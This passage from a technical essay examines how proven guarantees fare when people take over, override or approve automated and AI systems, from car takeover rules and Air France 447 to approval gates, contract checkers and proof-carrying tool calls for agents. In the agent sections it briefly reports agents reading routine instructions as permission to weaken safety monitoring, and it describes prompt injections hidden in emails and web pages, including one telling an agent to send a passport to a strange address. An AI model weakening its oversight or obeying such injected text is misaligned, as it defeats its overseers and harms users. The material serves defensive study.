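An unplanned event, such as roadworks or a load falling from a truck, triggers a demand only when the system detects it. The regulation requires a car approved for 130 km/h to detect objects at least 150 metres ahead, a distance it covers in 4.2 seconds. By the figures in the table, more than half of drivers would not have taken over by then. But the system must keep driving during the demand and brake hard if a collision is imminent. Stopping from 130 km/h at 5 m/s² takes 130 metres, so the car can stop itself within the required detection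 range. Protection from an obstacle ahead thus depends mainly on the car, and the 10 seconds is how long it must keep driving while it waits for the driver to take over.

Severe failures, such as the loss of a control unit or the power supply, are an exception. The system may then begin to stop at once and may no longer meet the regulation's other requirements, so the driver has the least time to take over when the system is least capable.

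The regulation also requires the system to check part of the assumption about the driver. The system must have detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds. If it hasn't, it warns the driver, and after 15 seconds of warning it issues a transition demand. When the driver takes the wheel in response to a demand, the system must normally confirm that the driver is attentive before it switches off. A driver who is looking mainly at the road or at the mirrors counts as attentive. This is a reasonable test of where the driver is looking, but a driver who passes it may still not understand why the system issued the demand.

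In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), these systems must drive at least as well as a competent human. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that the rules take effect in January 2027. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that the rules distinguish features that need a *fallback user*, someone who must resume control on request, from features that don't. A feature that needs a fallback user must check that the user is ready before it hands over control, and must bring the car to a safe state if nobody responds.

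It is less clear how many people a manufacturer must test to show that this works. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) records a European Commission proposal on what counts as sufficient testing of the fallback response. In it, the Commission asks manufacturers to justify their choice of scenarios but removes references to the number of users and to statistical methods for choosing a sample size. Without a sample size, an outsider can't tell whether the tests were large enough to reveal the slowest 1% of drivers.

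### When the person has the wrong picture

A driver can take over in time and still act wrongly because of *mode confusion*, which means believing the system is in a different state from its real one. The computer scientist John Rushby showed in 2002 that a model checker can find such cases. He described the machine and the person's idea of it as automata, ran them together on the same events, and had the checker search for a point where the two differ.

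One of his examples comes from a simulator session on the MD-88 airliner. The pilot sets a target altitude and expects the autopilot to level off there. In simplified form, the two automata go through these steps:

| Event | Autopilot's state | Pilot's idea of it |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot sets a target of 5,000 ft and climbs | Climbing, will level off | Climbing, will level off |
| Aircraft gets close to 5,000 ft | Levelling off, target no longer armed | Climbing, will level off |
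| Pilot adjusts the rate of climb | Climbing, will not level off | Climbing, will level off |

When the autopilot begins to level off, it clears the stored target. The pilot's adjustment then cancels the levelling-off as well, so the aircraft climbs through 5,000 feet. A reviewer could easily miss this combination, because each rule in the autopilot makes sense on its own and the second step looks harmless when both versions are meant to end at 5,000 feet. A model checker is more likely to find it because it tries every order of events.

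Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann published a related method, also in 2002. They observed that a person needs to track only the differences between the machine's internal states that matter for the task. Their method groups the states accordingly and checks the person's model for three faults: putting the machine in the wrong group, omitting something the machine can do, or including something it can't do. The method also exposes bad displays. If two states look the same on the display but respond to the same button in ways that differ for the task, no training can enable the pilot to predict what the button will do.

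If the search finds no disagreement, the designer has proved an invariant, which is that the person's idea of the machine's state always matches its actual state. The proof assumes that people have the idea described in the model. Analysts usually take that idea from manuals and training material, but a pilot may have forgotten a rule that seldom matters.

In most cars, touching the brake switches off cruise control. Under the United Nations lane-keeping regulation, braking without holding the wheel slows the car and triggers a transition demand, but the system remains active. A driver who relies on habit would think it was off. Thinking the system is on when it is off is more dangerous, because then nobody is steering. The regulation therefore requires a signal when the system switches off, and forbids the car from switching automatically to a lesser function that keeps steering or controlling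 the speed. It also requires emergency braking and similar safety systems to stay on.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes of an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet. Until then, the plane's software had protected it against a *stall*, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. A pilot could not raise the nose far enough to stall the plane, however hard they pulled back on the stick. This protection relied on valid airspeed readings. When the readings became inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to a mode called alternate law, which has no such protection.

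The pilot flying announced that he had the controls about a second after the autopilot disconnected. By response time, the measure used in most takeover studies, this was an excellent handover. But he pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled about a minute after the disconnection. At one point the stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. The aircraft hit the ocean 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

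The stall warning became misleading during the fall. When the measured airspeed dropped below 60 knots, the computers rejected the readings of the wing's angle and the warning stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled. A crew that didn't know this could take the silence to mean the aircraft was safe. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid and the warning came back.

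The crew had no advance warning, so T was zero in Li and colleagues' terms. The system noticed the failure only when it happened, and the guarantee "this aircraft will not stall, whatever the pilot does with the stick" ended just as the crew took control. Within a second, they lost both the autopilot and the stall protection, which had meant that a mistake with the stick could do little harm. The other pilot read out the change to alternate law from the display within about 20 seconds, but the crew do not seem to have understood what it meant for the way they were flying.

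The probes iced up so quickly that an earlier warning was probably impossible. However, a designer could keep the loss of airspeed readings from also causing the loss of the autopilot. The aircraft could still measure its pitch and control its thrust. The pilots' procedure for unreliable airspeed is to set a known pitch and thrust, and an autopilot could in principle do the same while the crew work out what has happened. Valid airspeed readings returned within about a minute, so holding the aircraft steady for that long might have been enough.

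### When nobody takes over

Bloem and colleagues include "Never Give Up" among their goals for synthesised systems, meaning that a system that can't guarantee success against every behaviour of its surroundings should still succeed when it can. Regulators have turned this into a specific duty for a car whose driver doesn't respond. The United Nations regulation requires the system to perform a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, which brings the car to a standstill with its hazard lights on. The system should choose the stopping place that reduces risk the most and aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s². If it can't change lanes, it stops in its own lane.

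Because the car stops itself if the driver doesn't take over, a guarantee is possible without any assumption about the driver. From 130 km/h, braking at 4 m/s² takes 9 seconds. If the manufacturer designs the car to start this manoeuvre exactly 10 seconds after the demand to take over, then within about 19 seconds either the driver has taken over or the car has stopped in its lane. The regulation gives only the earliest time the manoeuvre may start, so the designer has to set the latest. The guarantee also requires the brakes and sensors to work, which is doubtful after some of the severe failures that cause a demand.

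The property does not cover whether the car is safe where it stops. If it stops in a motorway lane, a driver approaching at 130 km/h, with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 5 m/s², needs about 185 metres to stop. Around a bend or in fog, that driver may not see the car in time. If the driver of the stopped car is unconscious, the car stays there, because the system switches off after the manoeuvre and the car is not allowed to move again without manual input.

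Moving a vehicle to a safer place to stop has risks too. In San Francisco in October 2023, another car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software classed the event as a side collision, so the taxi tried to pull over, as it would after a minor crash, and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over would have been sensible if that classification had been correct.

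GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records a comment by SAE, an engineering standards body, on the April 2026 draft of the new global rules. The draft required manufacturers to report when a vehicle failed to reach the safe state, called a *mitigated risk condition*. According to SAE, it did not require a report when a vehicle reached that state in an unsafe place, and did not define "unsafe place". If the final rules have the same gap, regulators could receive no reports of failures from a fleet that often stops in live traffic.

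The shop's refund agent can hold a payment until an employee is free, which preserves the cap and only delays the customer's refund. An aircraft can't wait, so its fallback must work until someone can land the plane. If the designers can't provide such a fallback, the guarantee for the whole flight has to include an assumption about how quickly and how well the crew will take control.

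## Advice that a person may reject

Many AI systems only make recommendations, and a person makes the final decision. A proof about such a system covers only the recommendations, so the proven property may not hold for the person's decision.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* makes a model output a set of answers instead of a single one. The set contains the right answer with probability at least 1 − α, where the designer chooses α.

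Suppose the shop has a model that sorts complaints by cause, such as "damaged", "late" or "wrong item", and wants sets with α = 0.1. It takes 99 past complaints whose true causes it knows and which it did not use to train the model. It gives each a score of 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the true cause, so a high score means the model did badly. The 90th smallest score becomes the threshold q. (With n past cases, the rank is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.) For a new complaint x, the set contains every cause y that scores no more than q:

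C(x) = {y : 1 − p(y | x) ≤ q}.

If q is 0.8, for example, the set contains every cause to which the model gives a probability of at least 20%.

The proof assumes that the 100 complaints, old and new, are *exchangeable*, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. So the score of the new complaint's true cause is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th. The score is no higher than q in 90 of those positions, so the set contains the true cause with probability at least 90%.

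This works however bad the model is, because a poor model produces larger sets. But the 90% is an average over all complaints, and the rate may be much lower for rare causes. Exchangeability fails if the complaints change, for instance after the shop starts selling furniture.

### From the set to the final choice

The theorem has no term for the person. Let c be the chance that the set contains the right answer, called its *coverage*. Let a be the person's accuracy when it does, and b their accuracy when it doesn't. The accuracy of the final choice is

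ca + (1 − c)b.

Conformal prediction controls only coverage, which is how often the set of answers it gives a person includes the right one. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) compares two imaginary users. One always recognises the right answer if it is in the set, and the other picks from the set at random. With 90% coverage and three answers in every set, the first is right 90% of the time and the second 30%. It is hard to tell where real people fall between the two. As *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes, a set doesn't show which of its answers are more credible.

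The designer can require the person to choose from the set, so that the final choice is always in it. But the person then can't correct a set that lacks the right answer, so b is zero and accuracy can't exceed c. A safety filter that acts last involves the same trade-off.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested whether the restriction helps. They had 2,751 people classify distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as dog, boat and oven, and collected 194,407 answers. In the strict version, participants had to choose from the set, while in the lenient version they could also click "Other" and pick any category. Without help, people were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier alone was right 84.8%. The strict version was more accurate than the lenient one across the whole competitive range of α.

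The formula suggests why, because at 95% coverage, one extra percentage point of accuracy when the set contains the right answer is worth as much as 19 points when it doesn't. People who choose an answer outside the set therefore have to be very good at judging when to do so. In the lenient version, people found the right answer outside the set less often than they missed one inside it. That comparison is a little unfair, since people also make wrong choices within the set when they can't leave it, but the accuracy curves are still better for the strict version. However, the participants were not specialists, and a doctor may have information about a patient that a classifier lacks.

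Restricting a person's choices can also cause errors. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, study cases where a person would have been right alone but goes wrong because of the system. They give a method for keeping the rate of such cases below a chosen limit, and find a trade-off between avoiding this harm and raising average accuracy.

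### Newer designs

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) applied the strict approach to a series of decisions. In a game, 1,600 participants fought a forest fire by choosing one burning square at a time. An AI agent scored the squares, and players could choose only those that scored close enough to the best. With the best cutoff, players did about 30% better than people with a free choice and 2.3% better than the AI agent alone.

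The settings range from no freedom for the person, where the AI in effect plays alone, to complete freedom, so the best setting can't be worse on average than either extreme. This guarantee about the outcome depends on the designer finding the best setting by experiment and on later users behaving like the people in the experiment.

In another approach, from *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025), the person proposes a set of answers and the AI revises it. The AI removes the right answer with probability at most ε if the person included it, and adds it with probability at least 1 − δ if the person left it out. These bounds assume exchangeability, which can fail as people learn what the AI is good at and change their proposals.

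A follow-up, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, removes this assumption. The system learns the right answer after each case and adjusts its thresholds by a step size η. Over T cases, the share in which the AI leaves out a right answer that the person had proposed is at most

ε + (1 + η)/(ηT),

whatever the person does. With η = 0.1 and 1,000 cases, the extra term is 1.1 percentage points.

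This theorem still covers only the AI's sets. In an experiment, 50 people estimated how many shapes were in pictures they saw for a second or less. With one version of the assistant, people whose first guess included the right number dropped that number in 5.1% of trials when the AI's set included it and in 35.3% when it did not. Limiting how often the AI omits the right number probably helps people keep it, but the 5.1% is a measured rate without a proven guarantee.

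### Fairness after people reverse decisions

Suppose a lender proves that its model approves the same share of applicants from two groups. Each group has 1,000 applicants, and the model approves 500 from each. Staff then reverse 10% of the approvals in the first group and 2% in the second, which leaves 450 approvals (45%) and 490 (49%). The theorem is still true of the model, but the lender no longer approves the two groups at the same rate.

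Reversed rejections count too. If the model approves a share r, and staff reverse a share v of approvals and w of rejections, the final rate is

r(1 − v) + (1 − r)w.

Staff could restore equality by approving 40 of the first group's 500 rejected applicants. The lender could also accept a weaker guarantee. If staff may reverse at most 5% of all decisions in each group, the final rates can differ by at most 10 percentage points.

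In Kentucky bail decisions, judges ignored lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants, according to *Ghosting the Machine* (2023). The recommendation tool was meant as a reform, but racial disparities grew and the total number of releases did not. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found that lenient recommendations raised lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases and widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores.

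Fair advice can produce unfair results even if nobody treats the groups differently. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) gave prediction sets to people who were free to answer outside them. The study had 600 participants, including a control group that received no sets, and three tasks: judging occupations from photographs, occupations from biographies, and emotions from speech. Some sets had 90% coverage overall, while others had roughly 90% coverage in every group, a common standard of fairness.

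Equalizing coverage across groups made their outcomes less equal. The researchers measured how much the sets improved the odds of a right answer in each group, then divided the largest improvement by the smallest. A ratio of 1 means all groups benefited equally.

| Task | Ratio with 90% coverage overall | Ratio with equal coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Occupations from photographs | 1.26 | 1.51 |
| Occupations from biographies | 1.12 | 1.33 |
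| Emotions from speech | 1.01 | 1.28 |

Equalising coverage requires enlarging the sets for groups that are hard for the model and shrinking them for the others. People do better with small sets, so the groups that were already easy gained most. Some of the differences for individual groups were not statistically significant, but the pattern was the same in all three tasks. Cresswell and colleagues recommend equalising set size instead of coverage.

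### How good judges' overrides are

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. When they did, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm.

The better judges seem to have used information the algorithm lacked. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that adding such information to a machine-learning model improved its predictions of the better judges' decisions and worsened its predictions of the other judges' decisions. The review calls this suggestive because there were only 62 judges.

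In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied how judges used risk scores in sentencing. Judges changed their sentences in response to the scores but also departed systematically from the recommendations, for example by being lenient towards young defendants, who often had high risk scores. The study found no detectable gain in public safety or fall in imprisonment. The leniency looks like an error if the only aim is to prevent reoffending, but many judges think young people deserve lighter sentences, and the algorithm's specification did not include that aim.

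### People and AI compared with either alone

The most comprehensive comparison is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The paper measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

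| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

In one of the experiments, the AI was right about which hotel reviews were fake 73% of the time, people 55% and the combination 69%. A guarantee of at least 70% accuracy would therefore hold for the AI alone but not for the combination. When the task was identifying birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

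These experiments predate today's models. AI now outperforms people at more tasks, which by this pattern should make losses more common, but they are not inevitable. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who made stock decisions with advice from a language model did about 10% better than the stronger of the two working alone.

### When breaking the bound is right

A person may be right to override a recommendation even if this breaks a proven bound. If the 50 applicants whom the lender's staff rejected in the first group had all submitted forged payslips that the model could not detect, staff would have been right to reject them. The final rates would still be 45% and 49%, which breaks the bound. Requiring staff to follow the model would restore the guarantee, but the lender would then approve 50 fraudulent applications.

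*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) gives errors in the data and unusual facts about a case as two reasons to let judges override an algorithm. Errors in the data often mean one of the proof's assumptions has already failed, so there may be no guarantee left for the override to break. Unusual cases are harder because a bound on averages can hold even when the recommendation in a particular case is wrong.

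There is some evidence that people notice such errors. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied staff who screened calls to a child-abuse hotline with the help of a risk score. A software fault had made some scores wrong, and staff were less likely to follow the tool in those cases. The recommendations can also be too severe. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports preliminary data from the first randomised trial of a pretrial risk score, suggesting that its recommendations might be harsher than necessary.

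### Measuring whether overrides help

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) distinguish the *opportunity*, the share of cases in which the person is right and the AI is wrong, from the *risk*, the share in which the AI is right and the person is wrong. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. When they took the most common answer from three unassisted people, the opportunity was 12.7% and the risk was 15.5%. Always using the people's answer instead of the AI's would therefore lower accuracy by 2.8 points, from 65.3% to 62.5%. Always choosing correctly between the two answers would raise it from 65.3% to 78.0%.

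People were worse at correcting the AI when it assisted them. On questions the AI got wrong, their accuracy was 20.6% when they saw three candidate answers from the AI with reasons, compared with 36.7% without help. On questions it got right, their accuracy was 7.3 points higher with help. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so an evaluator who looked only at that figure would have missed the drop on questions the AI got wrong. The comparison was observational, so the assistance may not explain the whole difference.

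An organisation can make the same count for its overrides. Suppose the shop's model identifies the right cause for 900 of 1,000 complaints, and employees override it 60 times. If 20 overrides correct an error, 30 replace a right answer with a wrong one and 10 swap one wrong answer for another, 890 of the final answers are right. To count this way, the shop has to record the recommendation, the final decision and the true cause. It should also ask some employees for their own answer before they see the model's, to find out whether seeing the advice keeps them from correcting errors.

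Often the outcome can be observed for only one of the two possible decisions. A court can see whether a released defendant reoffends, but not whether a jailed one would have. Angelova and colleagues developed statistical methods for this problem. Where the stakes are low, an organisation could instead follow the AI's recommendation in a random sample of the cases that people want to override, and compare the results. A lender could do this with small loans, but a court could not reasonably jail people at random.

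It also takes many overrides to judge one person. If someone's overrides in yes-or-no decisions are right 60% of the time, a standard test needs about 190 of them to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that person from someone who is guessing. The person's behaviour may change before then. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that just before an election, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, so a court that measured overrides only during the campaign would have had the wrong figure for the rest of the term.

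## Approving, excepting and stopping an AI agent's actions

Unlike a system that only makes recommendations, an AI agent can act without a person carrying out the action. It does this through *tools*, which are programs it can call to send an email, change a database or pay a customer. People can approve an action in advance, allow an exception to a rule, or stop the agent while it is working. Each of these interventions affects what the shop can prove about its refund agent.

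### How an exception changes the guarantee

Once managers may approve refunds above 100 dollars, the shop can guarantee only that the agent never pays more than 100 dollars unless an authorised person approved that payment. The check must then verify that each such approval is valid, so the proof depends on who gave the approval, what it covers and when it expires.

Identity means the approval came from someone authorized to give it. If the agent can write to the approval records, it can approve its own refunds. If a thief uses a manager's password, the check accepts the approval because it can verify only which account was used.

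Scope means that the approval covers one payment and names its order, amount and recipient. Without these limits, the agent could use a manager's approval of a 150-dollar payment to pay 900 dollars, or to pay 150 dollars twice.

Expiry matters because circumstances change. A manager might approve a refund on Monday, and a colleague might send the customer a replacement on Tuesday. If the agent pays the refund on Wednesday, the manager's reason for approving it no longer applies.

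*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a strict form of approval for agents that manage cloud infrastructure. Its reviewers are AI models, but the same format would work for people. Each signed vote contains a *hash* of the proposed action, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the text changes. It also contains a hash of the evidence and the current value of a counter that goes up whenever the system's state changes. The gate rejects votes that don't match, so an approval for 150 dollars can't release 160. The approval also works only once, because the payment raises the counter. In a busy system, unrelated changes would keep cancelling approvals, so He and Yu suggest separate counters for separate resources, which for the shop could mean one for each order.

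Sometimes the check can't determine whether an approval is valid, for instance because the staff directory is down. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) presents a method for writing contracts for business agents. The method makes the caller's authority a precondition and distinguishes a search that finds nothing from a search that fails. If an answer is missing, the agent must not substitute a default value. It must hold back or pass the case to a person, and state what is missing.

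The language model should not decide whether it has permission. In October 2026, OpenAI reported cases in which its agents had interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. A check that accepts only signed approvals won't treat a routine instruction as permission, although a person can still sign the wrong approval.

### Checking tool calls against a contract

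*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* presents ContrAgent, a supervisor that checks each of an agent's tool calls before the tool runs. It applies a fixed set of yes-or-no tests to the agent's *trace*, the ordered list of its tool calls. Examples are whether the agent called the refund tool, whether the amount is at most 42 dollars, and whether the caller holds a certain permission. Rules combine these tests with words such as "always", "until" and "eventually". The check uses no language model, so the same trace always gives the same result.

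One example contract requires an approval, forbids refunds before it, and caps each refund at 42 dollars. If the agent has the approval but proposes a 50-dollar refund, ContrAgent rejects the call before any money moves. It removes the rejected call from the trace and tells the agent why, or passes the case to a person if the contract requires that.

In this example, the limit still applies after the approval. The shop wants an approval to lift the limit for a single payment, and that rule takes more care to write. The rule "no refund until an approval" stops restricting the agent after the first approval, so the agent could then make any number of refunds. The shop's rule has to compare each refund with the order and amount in that refund's approval. ContrAgent can compare a field of a call with a stored value. But it treats permissions as facts about the agent's environment, so it can't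 check whether the person who granted one was right to do so.

An agent that is breaking a rule now can still satisfy it later, so ContrAgent gives one of four verdicts on the trace so far.

| Verdict | Example rule | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently satisfied | The agent asks for approval at least once | It has asked |
| Satisfied for now | No refund above 100 dollars without approval | The agent has made only small refunds |
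| Violated for now | A confirmation follows every refund | The agent has paid but not yet confirmed |
| Permanently violated | No refund above 100 dollars without approval | The agent has paid 150 dollars without approval |

A contract's assumption and guarantee each get such a verdict. If the assumption is permanently violated, the contract is *idle*, because the agent no longer has to meet the guarantee. If only the guarantee is permanently violated, the contract has *failed*. Otherwise it is *active*. When the session ends, no later action can satisfy an unmet rule, so a missing confirmation becomes a failure.

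The researchers tested ContrAgent on customer-service tasks in seven fields, including banking and healthcare, with 40 tasks in each. The rules permitted some tasks and forbade others. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is now an old model.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Median extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% | None |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
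| Second language model as judge | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

With a weaker model, putting the rules in the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. This is the main advantage of a check outside the model. The weaker model did make the agent less useful, as the share of permitted tasks it completed under ContrAgent fell from 90% to 68%.

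ContrAgent did worse on recordings, where it caught about 75% of 5,435 unsafe runs by 23 models. The researchers attribute the misses mainly to gaps in the rules. In another test, attackers hid instructions in the emails and web pages that an agent read. In recorded runs of GPT-4o, ContrAgent reduced the attacks' success rate from 47.7% to 11.1%. Across all the models in this test, 82% of the attacks it missed involved no malicious tool call, so an approval gate on tool calls would miss them too. Some of these attacks only changed the agent's written reply.

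### From the records to the world

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) requires the agent to supply a formal proof with every tool call. A program called the Airlock works out what the agent has to prove, checks the proof, and runs the call only if the proof is correct. Checking a proof is easy even when finding one is hard, so nobody has to trust the agent.

Let C(s) mean that the agreed clauses hold in state s, and let D(s, s′) mean that, according to the tool's model, a call that starts in s can pass through s′. For every state s that satisfies C and fits what the agent can see, the agent must prove that

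D(s, s′) holds for at least one s′, and C(s′) holds for every s′ with D(s, s′).

Without the "at least one" condition, the agent could vacuously prove anything about a call for which the model lists no outcomes.

In the paper's example, an agent arranges a trip with a budget of 2,000 euros. After committing 900, it can't prove that a booking for 1,200 is safe, so the Airlock won't run that call. An email then tells the agent to send the family's passport to a strange address. The agent tries, but the contract allows only the consulate to receive the passport, so no proof exists and the Airlock blocks the call without needing to recognise the email as an attack.

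Such a proof can include a person's judgement as a recorded fact. The parties may appoint an expert, either an AI model or a human reviewer, and accept the expert's recorded verdict as true. In the shop, the proof for a 150-dollar refund would include the manager's approval, but it could not show that the manager was right to approve the refund.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold at every instant while the contract runs, whatever the agent tries. This theorem assumes that the proof checker is sound, that the tools' models cover everything the tools can do, that the Airlock's own actions respect the clauses, and that the Airlock runs as designed. It concerns the *state*, which is the system as the tools would report it. Two further assumptions connect the state to the world:

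- *Fidelity*: the state remains a true description of the world. This fails if the payment provider charges a fee that the shop's records don't show.
- *Adequacy*: if the clauses hold in a true description, the world is safe in the sense the parties intended. This fails if the clauses cap each refund but the shop wanted to cap the order's total.

The agent must also have no way to act except through the Airlock. The designers can then justify the tools' models and fidelity once, without studying each new agent.

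Ciliberto and colleagues provide machine-checked proofs in Lean but no experiments, so it is unclear how often an agent could find its proofs in time. A proof can also go out of date, so each one must allow for a stated number of steps the Airlock may have taken since the agent last saw the state. After that many steps, the request lapses.

*GraphFlow* records human decisions as assumptions and also shows them in the workflow itself. Its diagrams put software, outside systems, AI and people in separate lanes. The paper warns that approvals can be wrong.

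An early version ran 8,728 workflows at three clinics in 2025 and completed 97.08% of them, counting a workflow as complete once it created the first order in the patient-record system. The rate was 88.90% at the clinic that belonged to a larger organisation. Runs commonly failed because of faulty patient records or missing permissions, such as a doctor's account that could not place orders in one department. A proof that depends on who may approve what therefore needs accurate permission records, which can be hard to keep. The pilot did not test the proofs, which the developers had not yet built, or whether people's approvals were right.

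### Testing the gate and the approver

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested an approval gate for simulated robots in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*. The system blocked all high-risk requests that lacked approval when it had the gate, and none when it didn't. But the experiment assigned approvals at random. An approver who decided by coin toss would let through about half the dangerous requests, and the gate would still block 100% of the unapproved ones. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only the gate and leave human judgement to a future study.

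People who are asked to approve an agent's actions usually do. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may be harmless, so the high rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. The interface also affects how often people approve. Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded over 25 million browser warnings and found that users clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only 33% of Firefox's.

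To judge human approvers, we need to know what they do when the machine is wrong. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly or against other evidence. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists were right 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Even the most experienced, who were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, were right only 46% of the time when it was wrong.

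### How many errors get through

Let e be the share of the agent's proposals that are wrong, and c the share of those that the approver catches. The share of all proposals that are wrong and still go through is

e(1 − c).

If the agent proposes 10,000 refunds and 2% are wrong, an approver who catches 80% of the 200 errors lets 40 through, while one who catches 20% lets 160 through. The formula leaves out the good refunds that the approver wrongly rejects, which the shop should count separately.

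When an agent makes fewer errors, its approver can miss a larger share of them, because people tend to miss things they rarely see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in images of cluttered bags. Participants missed 16% of the tools when 10% of the bags contained one, and 30% when 1% did. If approvers behaved the same way, reducing the agent's error rate from 10% to 1% of actions would reduce the errors that get through from 1.6% to 0.3%, which is about a fifth of the original figure rather than a tenth.

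The catch rate, c, also depends on the kind of error. Suppose an approver catches 95% of obvious errors and 20% of plausible ones. In a test with equal numbers of both, c is 57.5%, but if three quarters of the agent's errors in real use are plausible, c is only about 39%. The shop could measure c by mixing fake requests, with payment disabled, into the normal queue, but the fake requests have to resemble the agent's own mistakes.

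Adding a second approver helps only if the two make different mistakes. Let m = 1 − c be the chance that one approver misses an error, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. Both miss it with probability

m² + ρm(1 − m).

With an error rate of 2% and two approvers who each catch 80%, the results are:

| Correlation ρ | Both miss an error | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 0.08% of proposals |
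| 0.5 | 12% | 0.24% |
| 1 | 20% | 0.40%, the same as with one approver |

He and Yu tested AI reviewers on proposed changes to cloud systems, such as deleting backups or opening a firewall. An agent that reviewed its own proposals approved 18.5% of the unsafe ones. A panel whose reviewers all used the same model did no better, at 21.0%. A panel whose reviewers used different models and had different roles, some with a veto, approved 0.3%, or about 2 of 600 trials. The one-model panel used a small model and the mixed panel included larger ones, so diversity may not explain the whole improvement.

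Human reviewers can also share blind spots, though He and Yu did not measure this. Two managers who read the same summary written by the agent will probably miss the same omission. The second manager would add more protection by reading the original complaint and the payment history instead.

Asking for fewer approvals may also help. If managers see only refunds above 100 dollars, they have more time for each one, and the proof covers the smaller refunds without their approval. The shop then has to accept that nobody checks whether it owed the customer those smaller refunds.

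### Stopping halfway through an action

Stopping an agent partway through an action can break a proven guarantee. Suppose one account holds 600 dollars and another holds 400, and the invariant is that they always total 1,000. The agent starts to move 100 dollars from the first account to the second, but someone stops it after the debit and before the credit. The accounts now hold 500 and 400 dollars, for a total of 900. The proof showed only that a complete transfer preserves the total, and this transfer was never completed.

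The standard remedy is an *atomic action*, which takes effect completely or not at all. A database can achieve this by writing both changes to a log and then adding a mark that commits them. When the database restarts after an interruption, it finishes both changes if the mark is there and discards both if it isn't, so the total is 1,000 either way.

This works within one database, but the shop can't make a bank's computers part of its own transaction. It can instead use a weaker invariant, in which the two accounts plus any money in transit add up to 1,000. After the debit, the accounts hold 500 and 400, and 100 is in transit. Ciliberto and colleagues need clauses of this kind because their guarantee has to hold during a payment as well as after it. The money could still stay in transit forever, so the shop also needs a deadline by which the money must arrive or be returned.

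Whether a guarantee survives a stop also depends on the order of the agent's steps. Suppose refunds on an order may not exceed 100 dollars in total, and the agent pays 60 before it records the payment. If someone stops it between the two steps, the records still show zero, so after a restart it could pay another 100, for a total of 160. If the agent records the 60 first, the same interruption leaves a record of a payment that never happened. The customer may have to wait for the money, but total refunds stay within the cap.

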